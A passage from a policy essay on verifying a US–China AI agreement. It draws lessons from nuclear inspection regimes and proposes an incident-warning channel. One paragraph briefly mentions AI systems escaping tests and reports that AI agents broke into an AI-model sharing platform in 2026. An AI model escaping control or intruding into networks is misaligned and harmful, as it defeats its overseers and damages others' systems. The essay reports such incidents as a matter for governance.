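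The United States and China could begin without such a body, as the missile treaty shows, but other countries would need it more. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating that treaty, and Russia denied it. Inspections had ended in 2001, and the evidence came mostly from American intelligence. NATO's members did not jointly declare Russia in breach until December 2018. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run, India or Brazil would have even less reason than NATO's members had to accept its word. Countries that had limited their own AI programmes as part of the agreement would want an assessment from someone other than Washington.

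### Does trust have to come first?

The Korean talks are the best evidence that inspections work only once some trust exists. Cheon thought the two Koreas were wrong to attempt inspections before building trust, and that Argentina and Brazil had taken the steps in the right order. Xiao argues similarly that progress in the official talks on AI will depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". The history of ABACC fits this view, because its inspections mostly confirmed what Argentina and Brazil already believed about each other.

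One participant with experience of the South American system disagreed with the order of steps in Cheon's plan and argued that the Koreas should speed up the inspections they had already promised. Before the first inspection, each side has to list its plants and materials, receive preliminary visits and answer questions, as Argentina and Brazil had done. This work builds confidence because spending a year resolving discrepancies with a foreign counterpart gives a person better grounds for trust than hearing speeches about friendship.

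The missile treaty also supports this view, since the two sides accepted inspections while they still distrusted each other, and in 1991 they signed another treaty with more inspections. But Gorbachev was transforming Soviet policy in those years, so relations might have improved without the inspectors. Whatever trust the inspectors built also didn't last long enough to keep the United States from leaving the treaty in 2019.

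Both views can be partly right, because a government can doubt another's intentions and still expect it to follow a procedure. American inspectors at Votkinsk could do their work without believing that the Soviet Union was friendly, as long as they expected the guards to let them in the next morning. The two Koreas never developed that kind of expectation, and Washington and Beijing have had few chances to find out whether they could. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

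The new incident channel could provide some of that experience. Argentina and Brazil told each other about their enrichment breakthroughs before announcing them. The United States and China could likewise warn each other when an AI system escapes from a test or attacks a foreign network. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xiao writes that a Chinese company's open model reportedly helped contain them. An early warning would help the other government distinguish an accident from an attack, without having to reveal how the model works.

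Such warnings would also give each government a record to judge the other by. Each could compare the other's warnings with what its own companies and intelligence agencies had seen, and ask about anything left out. A false notice could do harm if nobody questioned it, and Argentina never pressed Brazil about the Cachimbo shafts. The two governments could agree from the start that each may ask for the technical logs behind a few of the other's notices every year.
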